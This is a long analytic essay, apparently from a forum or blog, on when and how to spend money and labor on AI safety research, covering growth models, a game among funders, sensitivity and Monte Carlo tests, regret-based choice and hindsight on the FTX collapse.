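One correction is to let the stock of research grow instead of decaying, as if outsiders did research in proportion to what already exists. At 10 percent a year, one unit of research added today becomes about 20 units in 30 years. This is the lasting proportional increase from Cotton-Barratt's growth model, so the correction credits the funder with everything that outsiders later add because of the early work. It also makes the total grow explosively. To limit this, Cook and Corlouer proposed having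 outside research grow more slowly than the stock.

The other is to raise the discount rate to cover the chance that somebody else solves the problem and makes the funder's work redundant. In that version, outsiders contribute nothing until they solve the whole problem. As the post acknowledges, their solution would take the funder by surprise, whereas real progress by others is usually visible years ahead.

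Both corrections favor spending early, but outside research doesn't always do so. The post also mentions a more direct repair, which is to add a separate term *y*(*t*) for others' research:

d*R*/d*t* = *x*^0.3 + *y*(*t*) − 0.03*R*.

The effect of others' work depends on the returns curve. In the hard case, one more unit of preparedness raised the chance of success by 0.2 percentage points in 2022, when an even chance was 64 units away. If others supply those 64 units, the funder's next unit adds 1.25 points, about six times as much. If they supply 128, it adds 0.2 points again, and if they supply 200, it adds less than 0.01. A funder should save more for the 2030s if it expects others to bring the field to the steep part of the curve in that decade, but should spend the money on something else if it expects them to go far beyond it.

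The separate term suits outsiders who draw on different people, such as university departments with their own students. If other funders hire from the same pool, they make researchers harder to recruit, so their spending should be added to the funder's own before the exponent is applied. A funder spending \$200 million a year while others spend \$1.8 billion would then get a fifth as much research from an extra dollar as it would if the others spent nothing.

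### A game among funders

Philip Trammell raised a more basic objection in a comment on the post. He wrote that treating the schedule as an optimization problem is largely right for someone who allocates the entire AI safety budget and whose choices don't affect others such as AI developers. Someone who allocates only part of the budget faces a game theory problem, because their best schedule depends on what other funders do, and the other funders' best schedules may depend on theirs. Such problems soon become too hard to solve as a modeler adds realistic features. Trammell didn't know whether AI safety was close enough to having one big funder for optimization to be the better guide.

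Cook replied that the project had started with a narrower area, the risk that AI causes extreme suffering, which had roughly one large funder. He agreed that the assumption fits existential risk less well but still thought it good enough, because the people working on AI risk share a goal and, he guessed, don't much change how AI companies behave. The first reason has weakened since 2022. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, accounts for only a little over half of the giving that Manifund expects in 2026.

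In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) studies a simple game of this kind. Two funders care about total spending on the same cause, but one discounts the future more than the other. Each has a fixed budget that earns interest until it is spent. Real donors also differ in how much they discount the future. Trammell cites a survey question answered by 377 people in the effective altruism community, of whom 44 percent did not discount benefits merely for coming later, while 10 percent discounted them by at least 5 percent a year.

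In an illustrative case, each funder has \$1 billion, earns 5 percent interest and gets logarithmic returns to each year's spending. The impatient funder discounts at 10 percent a year and the patient one at 2 percent. Acting alone, each would start spending at once. If they commit to their schedules at the same time, each pays only for the years it cares about more, relative to the other funder. The impatient funder pays for everything in the first 18 years, and the patient one pays for everything after that.

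The impatient funder can do better by committing first. If she does, she spends everything in less than 12 years, knowing that the patient funder will have to take over. On the day he takes over, total spending falls by 55 percent.

If the two can watch each other and revise their plans, many outcomes are possible, including some that both prefer to dividing the years between them. They can sustain these by threatening to return to that division. But only the 12-year division also follows from games with a fixed end date as that date moves further into the future.

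The dates in the example don't apply to AI safety, because the model has no deadline and assumes that spending helps only in the year it happens. Adding a 10 percent hazard rate to both discount rates shortens the time until the switch from 18 years to about five. Funders of AI safety may also seem to differ in patience when they actually disagree about the deadline, which evidence could settle.

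A variant of the model answers part of the objection. Suppose the impatient funder ignores the patient one and spends 10 percent of her remaining money each year. The patient funder waits about 14 years, until her spending has fallen to the total he wants, and from then on he makes up the difference. Total spending then follows exactly the schedule he would choose if he controlled all the remaining money. If he started with more than 80 percent of the money, he could do this from the first day. So a single planner's solution is still useful to someone who controls only part of the budget, because it gives the total to aim for.

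### Filling the gaps

A planner can estimate what the rest of the field will do and then add work where the total falls furthest short of the ideal. The table gives an example with four areas that have separate logarithmic returns. The first column of numbers shows how a single planner would divide 10,000 researcher-years, and the last shows the value of one more researcher-year, where 1 means that others are already doing the ideal amount.

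| Research | Ideal total | Others will do | Value of one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable, for an early deadline | 2,000 | 2,500 | 0.8 |
| Exploratory, for an early deadline | 2,000 | 500 | 4.0 |
| Measurable, for a late deadline | 3,000 | 5,000 | 0.6 |
| Exploratory, for a late deadline | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1.5 |

A funder who can add 1,000 researcher-years should put 900 into exploratory research for an early deadline and 100 into exploratory research for a late one. Dividing the 1,000 in the ideal proportions would achieve about a third less, because half would go to areas that others already cover. The funder can't remove the excess work in the measurable areas, so the ideal total for an area is a target only if others fall short of it.

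There are reasons to expect companies to leave gaps of roughly this kind. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that a developer gains from making its model safer because business customers bear some of the cost of failures and will pay more for a safer model. Competition among those customers generally increases investment in safety. But the analysis leaves out catastrophic risks, which customers may not pay to reduce. Competition among developers seems to have the opposite effect. In a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, dividing the industry's resources among more developers shifts those resources toward speed.

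Exploratory research is also less attractive to companies because it costs a lot before it produces anything and competitors can use the findings for free. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies therefore probably do too little of it, though this is inferred from how research usually works rather than measured. *Expert Survey* (2025), a report on research priorities in AI reliability and security, notes that other gaps may persist because funders don't know about them, and recommends that governments identify and publicize them.

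Publicity can lead to overfunding if everyone reacts to it at once. Ten funders who each added 900 researcher-years to the second row would bring it to 9,500, almost five times the ideal. If another funder was already about to fill that gap, filling it first only frees their money for the next gap, where a researcher-year is worth about 1.5 instead of 4. Funders with similar aims can avoid both problems by telling each other their plans.

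The same reasoning applies to when donors should give. If returns to each year's funding are logarithmic, investing a dollar to give later is better only if the dollar grows faster than other people's giving. Suppose investments return 20 percent a year and others' giving grows by 50 percent a year. After three years the dollar is worth \$1.73, but annual funding is 3.4 times as large, so the saved money does about half as much good as it would have at the start.

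Donors already disagree about this. A draft by William MacAskill, as its critics describe it, suggests that a large donor might give about 5 percent of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029 and keep most of the rest for the period when AI progress becomes extremely fast. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence* proposes 30 to 50 percent. It accepts that AI investments may do very well, but points out that many future donors already own shares in AI companies, so the same returns would increase their giving too. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, the blogger jefftk (2025) considered drawing on his savings to give earlier, because Anthropic's employees might soon have billions of dollars to donate. That money could still arrive late or go to other causes, and waiting would do less harm if the field could by then absorb more of it.

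## Testing whether the answer holds

Nearly every number in these models is somebody's guess, so a planner who has found a best schedule needs to know whether it would still be best under different guesses. To test the schedule, the planner can vary one input at a time, vary all the inputs together, change the structure of the model, and compare past advice with what happened later.

### Vary one input at a time

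In the simplest test, Cook and Corlouer reran their full model after changing one input, or a few closely related ones, and kept the rest at their defaults. This shows in which direction each input changes the answer.

| Input | Values tried | Effect on early spending |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 0.5%, 2%, 5% a year | Faster at higher rates |
| Growth of money | 5% throughout; 10% falling to 5%; 20% falling to 8.5% | Slower if money grows slowly |
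| Starting money | \$400 million, \$4 billion, \$40 billion | A larger share each year if there is more money |
| Exponents on research and influence spending | 0.15 and 0.1; 0.3 and 0.2; 0.45 and 0.3 | Faster at higher exponents |
| Effect of existing research on new research | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | Faster at both −0.5 and 0.5 |
| Fire alarm period | None; 10% of money over six months; 20% over a year | Faster with an alarm |

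A higher discount rate makes late success count for less, and slow growth reduces the money available to spend. Even with slow growth, the best spending rate stayed above the 3 percent or less that Cook and Corlouer thought the community was spending. A richer funder should spend a larger share of its money because it can reach the steep part of the S-shaped curve right away. A poorer funder does better by saving until it can get there.

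The result for existing research is harder to explain. Both settings raise early spending. At 0.5, earlier findings make new research cheaper, for example by dividing the field into problems that people can work on in parallel. At −0.5, research becomes more expensive as it accumulates, as it would if a few people had to solve a few problems in order. Cook and Corlouer found the increase at −0.5 surprising and left it for later work.

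Part of the reason may be that the test changes today's price of research as well as how that price will change. The model multiplies new research by *R*^*α*, where *R* is the stock of research and *α* is the setting being tested. With the default stock of about 27 units, an *α* of 0.5 makes each dollar buy five times as much research immediately, and an *α* of −0.5 makes it buy a fifth as much. Dividing *R* by its 2022 value before applying the exponent would keep today's price fixed and test only how serial or parallel the work is.

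Compared with no fire alarm, the short alarm increased the discounted chance of success by 36 percent and the long one by 56 percent. With an alarm, the best schedule also spent more before the warning, which is surprising because a funder who knows a warning will come might be expected to save more for it. Cook and Corlouer guessed that the alarm works like extra starting money. Another possible reason is that, in their equations, earlier research makes last-minute research more productive.

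There is little reason to trust the two percentages, because the alarm equations depend on whether money is measured in millions or billions. Trammell, who pointed out this error, thought the model's mistakes were large enough to make its quantitative conclusions unreliable. He still recommended it as a starting point for anyone willing to check the details.

Changing one input at a time can also miss important combinations. With a median arrival date of 2050, medium difficulty and the other settings at their defaults, the best plan is to spend about 10 percent a year. But if research is a poor substitute for influence, the best plan for the same date and difficulty can be to spend heavily now, before competition makes influence too expensive. Someone who varied only the date would conclude that a late median always favors patience.

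Cotton-Barratt's direct-work model is simple enough to test by hand. It multiplies three ratios that compare early AI (within 20 years) with late AI (20 to 70 years). Its median answer was that extra work on early AI is worth 3.3 times as much as extra work on late AI. The next table replaces each median with the lowest and highest estimates that Cotton-Barratt collected.

| Ratio varied | Estimates | Value of early work relative to late work |
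|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | 0.17 to 1.7 | 2.6 to 26 |
| Relevance of present work, early to late | 0.5 to 3 | 1.1 to 6.6 |
| Total research by the deadline, late to early | 1.4 to 30 | 0.46 to 9.9 |
| All three | | 0.12 to 153 |

Only the research total can reverse the advice by itself. With all three ratios at their lowest, late work is worth about eight times as much as early work, and with all three at their highest, early work is worth 153 times as much as late work. In the growth model, the value of early work relative to late work ranges from 0.17 to 17, and either of the model's two ratios can reverse the advice by itself.

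A planner using the direct model should therefore put the most effort into estimating how much research the field will have done by an early deadline and by a late one. Cotton-Barratt thought better estimates might be easy to get, since hardly anyone had studied these quantities and people could start by sharing the reasons for their estimates.

### Vary everything together

The range from 0.12 to 153 shows that the inputs can reverse the advice, but not how often they would. The direct model's five estimates of relevance and five of the research total make 25 pairs. Early work is worth more in 19 of these pairs with the median probability ratio of 0.22, in 17 with the lowest ratio, and in all 25 with the highest. If early and late AI are equally likely, which is closer to current forecasts, early work is worth more in 24.

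These counts treat every estimate as equally credible and every pairing as equally plausible. Even so, they support Cotton-Barratt's tentative preference for early work better than the two extremes do, because most combinations favor early work.

For a model with 40 inputs, the equivalent is a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a random value for each input, calculates how well a schedule would do, and repeats this many times. The planner then looks for the schedule with the best average result. A reader of Cook and Corlouer's post suggested using 100 or 1,000 samples, since each calculation takes a while.

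Cook and Corlouer added such a simulation to their post in November 2022. It varied nearly all the inputs and allowed investment returns to be negative in some years. Among plans that spend a fixed share of capital every year, divided equally between research and influence, the best rate was 4 to 6 percent. Among plans that change the rate once, in 2030, the best spent about 8 percent a year before then and about 6 percent afterward.

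These rates are well below the 35 percent in the most urgent of the nine main cases. A fixed plan has to work for both early and late deadlines, whereas each main case has its own distribution of dates and its own schedule. The simulation also assumed that spending stayed as productive during a fire alarm as before it, rather than becoming much less productive. This made saving for the alarm more attractive, and according to the post, the rates would probably be higher without the alarm. An alarm therefore raises early spending if money spent during it achieves little, but probably lowers early spending if that money is useful.

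The post takes the simulation as further evidence that the community was spending too slowly, but this evidence is weaker than that from the nine cases. The community's estimated rate was only slightly below 4 percent, where the best fixed range starts. The simple plan that the nine optimal schedules beat also has a rate of 4 percent.

The simulation used few samples, and the post calls the results preliminary. A run that allowed four different rates over time was even less reliable, and the post advises against taking it too seriously.

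Sample size matters because the chance of success varies much less between schedules than between draws. Suppose it has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across draws. With 100 draws, the average has a standard error of 2 points, which could easily hide a one-point difference between two schedules. A planner can estimate that difference more precisely by testing both schedules on the same draws. If the difference has a standard deviation of 3 points across draws, its standard error is 0.3 points.

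Related inputs should also vary together. If AI arrives early, shares in AI companies will probably have risen quickly beforehand, making the donors who own them richer. Drawing these inputs independently would too often combine early AI with poor donors.

### Why exact dates matter little

Cook and Corlouer found that the best schedule was usually 5 to 15 percent better than spending only what the money earns each year. Because the advantage is so small, a planner can get the dates somewhat wrong and lose very little.

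Moving a change of plan slightly earlier or later than the best date makes almost no difference, since otherwise some other date would be better. Losses then grow roughly with the square of the error. In the ten-year recruiting illustration, the best time to switch to research was after 6.7 years. Switching a year too early or too late loses 4 to 6 percent of the research. Switching two years too early loses 12 percent, and two years too late loses 27 percent.

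The same reasoning applies to whole schedules. If the best schedule does 15 percent better than a simple one, a schedule halfway between them should get about three quarters of that gain. A funder that can't decide between spending 8 and 10 percent next year has little reason to keep refining the model.

Large errors about the deadline matter more. Cook compared two distributions for the arrival of AGI, one with a median of 2027 and the other with a median of 2039. If a funder goes from near certainty in the later distribution to near certainty in the earlier one, changing its schedule to match raises its chance of success, judged by its new beliefs. The increase is 40 percent according to the post's summary, or 35 percent according to its worked example. Changing the schedule after the opposite shift in beliefs raises the chance by about 20 percent. In the alternate model, which is about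 capacity instead of money, the two gains are 45 and 18 percent.

It isn't clear which mistake is worse in general. Judging by these figures, false confidence in a late deadline is worse, but elsewhere the post says that people who are very confident in an early deadline have the most to gain from studying timelines, especially if the problem is hard.

People gain little or no benefit from changing their confidence in the early distribution by less than 10 percentage points, or from moving it from 40 to 60 percent. Research on timelines is therefore worth most to people whose views it could change substantially. Cook also thought the community was spending so far below the best rate that spending somewhat faster made sense under either distribution.

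### Change the structure

Varying the inputs can't reveal an error in the equations. Cotton-Barratt warned that his models' results depended heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. The table shows how much they do, assuming that the field will have done 5,000 researcher-years of research by an early deadline or 50,000 by a late one, which matches his median ratio of 10. It keeps his other two medians and changes only the returns curve.

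| Returns curve | Value of early work relative to late work |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 3.3 |
| Square-root | 1.0 |
| S-shaped, even chance at 5,000 researcher-years | 830 |
| S-shaped, even chance at 16,000 | 3.3 |
| S-shaped, even chance at 50,000 | 0.013 |

With square-root returns, which may suit young fields better, the advantage of early work disappears. With an S-shaped curve, the result depends on where the curve is steep. If the steep part is near the total work done by the early deadline, the field will almost certainly have solved the problem by the late deadline, so extra work for the late deadline adds almost nothing. Extra work for the early deadline has almost no chance of helping if the steep part is near the late total.

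These effects are far larger than any from changing the inputs. But they apply only if the planner knows something about how hard the problem is, and a planner with no idea should go back to roughly the logarithmic curve. The S-shaped rows show how the results would change if better evidence about difficulty became available.

How AI labor combines with human labor has a smaller effect on this comparison. Suppose AI systems will do as much research as people by the early deadline, and nine times as much by the late one. If the two kinds of labor add, the totals are 10,000 and 500,000 researcher-years, and human work on the early scenario is worth about 17 times as much as human work on the late one. If they multiply, with equal weights, the ratio is again 3.3, so early work has the advantage in both cases.

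The choice of model has more effect on which work people should do. According to *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, the multiplicative model makes it especially important to develop ambitious ideas that the next generation of AI won't make obsolete. A reader who replied to the post described something like the multiplicative model from experience. This reader found language models useful only for questions the reader could almost answer already, because only then could the reader quickly spot a wrong answer. The reader added that language models can make an incompetent user worse.

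Some choices make sense under both models. Another reply recommended three kinds of work for the period before AI does most research: work on the oversight that people need before they can use AI researchers safely; work on problems that will be hard to speed up with AI, such as conceptual questions and policy; and work on problems that a few years of human effort could turn into ones AI can help with. If human and AI labor add up, this work supplies what AI can't supply soon enough, and if they multiply, it makes the AI labor more productive.

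The objective is also part of a model's structure. In an earlier draft of *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, money left over after AGI arrived had no value. The recommended spending per decade was therefore much higher than in the final version, and under some conditions all the money was spent by a certain point. The writer worried that this assumption made the answer trivial, since donors with nothing else to buy would spend a lot on safety. The final version gives leftover money a value equal to its logarithm. An earlier deadline called for faster spending in both versions and in most of Cook and Corlouer's cases, but the recommended rates changed with almost every new assumption.

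A model's time steps also limit the questions it can be used to answer. This one sets spending once per decade for two centuries so that a computer can solve it, which means it can't help someone choose between spending this year and next.

### Choosing when people dispute the probabilities

After these tests, people may still disagree about which deadline or structure to believe. They can compare schedules by regret, which is how much worse a schedule does in a given case than the best available schedule for that case.

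The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 people who have already done 1,000 researcher-years, with logarithmic returns and a yield of 0.3 from recruiting. Each cell gives the chance of success, then the regret in percentage points.

| Schedule | Deadline in 3 years | Deadline in 10 years | Deadline in 20 years | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research throughout | 20% (0) | 35% (11) | 44% (27) | 27 |
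| One third of labor in research throughout | 12% (8) | 36% (10) | 65% (6) | 10 |
| Recruit for eight years, then research | 0% (20) | 45% (0) | 71% (0) | 20 |

Dividing the labor isn't the best choice for any of these deadlines, but its largest regret is only 10 points, compared with 20 and 27 for the other choices. People who can't agree on probabilities could choose it for that reason. If half of the labor went into research instead of a third, the largest regret would be about 10.5, so the exact share again matters little.

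Even rough probabilities are still useful. If the 10- and 20-year deadlines are equally likely, dividing the labor has the best average result as long as the chance of a three-year deadline is between about 38 and 59 percent. Two people who put that chance at 40 and 55 percent therefore don't need to settle their disagreement to choose a plan. Someone who puts it at 10 percent should recruit first, and someone who puts it at 80 percent should do research throughout.

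Regret also depends on which deadlines are in the table. Adding deadlines of one year and 40 years wouldn't change the choice of the divided schedule, but removing the three-year deadline would make recruiting first the best plan in every remaining case. Including a far-fetched case can therefore determine which plan is chosen, so the table should contain only cases that informed people find reasonably likely. The columns could also be different returns curves, or the additive and multiplicative models, instead of deadlines.

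### Compare past advice with events

Some of this advice dates from 2014, when Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years away, between about 2039 and 2049. It is too early to say whether he was right, although many forecasters now expect very capable AI sooner. Ord now argues for planning around a wide range of dates in *Broad Timelines*.

His advice could be right even if his dates were wrong. He recommended a decade of mostly course setting, self-improvement and growth. In the simplest recruiting model, with a yield of 0.3 and a deadline at the start of 2030, a community should recruit until the second half of 2026. If recruits need two years of training, it should stop in 2024. A planner in 2014 who knew the deadline was 2030 would therefore have given much the same advice for the first ten years. The mistake would do serious harm only if the community kept following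 the original timetable.

In 2026, the EA Forum featured Ord's essay again and asked readers whether the community had divided its resources well in the decade after he wrote, and whether it should have put more into funding, power, general expertise, and a larger and more cohesive community. One reader was reluctant to question what had been a marked success, but thought the community still had too little talent and power for the problems it wanted to solve, and that people and resources had several times been drawn away from projects that were producing growth. Another thought it might have been worth investing in growth as the School for Moral Ambition does, and recommended working with that organization. A third said people who expect AI soon were more dominant in the discussion than their arguments deserved.

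The third comment is almost the reverse of Cotton-Barratt's worry in 2015 that people would neglect the possibility of early AI. Few forecasters would now put the chance of AI by 2035 as low as the 18 percent that his median estimate implied, so his worry looks well founded. He also warned that too much work on early AI could suggest false confidence that it was coming soon. If AI then didn't arrive when expected, people might find it harder to win attention for the later risk. That could still happen if forecasts for the next few years turn out wrong.

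More direct research in 2015 would not necessarily have helped. Researchers who tailored their work to a particular design in 2015 could not have anticipated the transformer. Some work from that time may have stayed useful, such as general methods and the training of people who now lead research groups. A fair judgment of his advice would depend on which projects the extra effort would have gone to.

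The funding estimate provides a clearer test. Cook and Corlouer published their post on October 24, 2022, and FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, went bankrupt less than three weeks later. Without his \$17 billion, their estimate of effective altruist money falls from \$32.3 billion to \$15.3 billion, and the same share for AI risk comes to about \$1.9 billion instead of \$4 billion. Their growth rate also falls, from 20 percent a year to about 6 percent, because the total grew only from \$10 billion in 2015 to \$15.3 billion in 2022.

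Cook and Corlouer's best guesses were badly off, but both corrected figures fall inside their 90 percent ranges, which were \$1 billion to \$15 billion for money and 5 to 40 percent for growth. The harder problem is that a single event changed both inputs, since Bankman-Fried's fortune accounted for much of both the money and the growth. A simulation that drew the two independently would rarely have produced such low values for both.

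In the single-input tests, less money and slower growth both lower the share that a funder should spend each year. Forecasts for AGI moved earlier at about the same time, which usually raises that share. Tristan Cook later wrote that he hoped to publish a follow-up assuming less funding and shorter timelines.

The collapse could be a reason to spend sooner, because money that donors plan to give later can vanish before they give it. But an organization that had hired staff expecting more grants from Bankman-Fried would have had to let them go, which could be a reason to spend later. The model assumes a smooth growth rate, so it leaves out both possibilities.

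The next large surprise may be a gain in funding. In December 2025, jefftk noted that investors were discussing a valuation of \$300 billion for Anthropic, many of whose early employees have ties to effective altruism. A prediction market put the median date for the company's initial public offering at June 2027. Within a few years, planners had to allow for losing one huge fortune and possibly gaining several others. They can represent such changes better by adding or removing whole donors than by adjusting the growth rate.

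Hindsight of this kind can show whether an input was wrong and whether the planner's range was wide enough. It is much less useful for judging probabilities, because each one is tested only once. If AI arrives before 2035, someone who gave that a 60 percent chance would gain credibility over someone who gave it 18 percent, but only by a factor of 3.3, which isn't enough to settle which of them had the better method.

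It also can't show what would have happened under another schedule. Nobody knows how many researchers the field would have today if it had spent more on recruiting after 2014, or how many of them would have joined anyway. The result that all these models are meant to improve, whether very capable AI goes well, is still unknown.

A planner can make the next comparison more useful by recording predictions that can be checked soon. In a timing model, these could include the number of researchers in two years, the field's yearly budget, the cost of hiring one more person and the share of today's findings still in use. Checking those four predictions in 2028 would test the equations for growth, money and relevance, even if nobody can yet tell whether the schedule worked.
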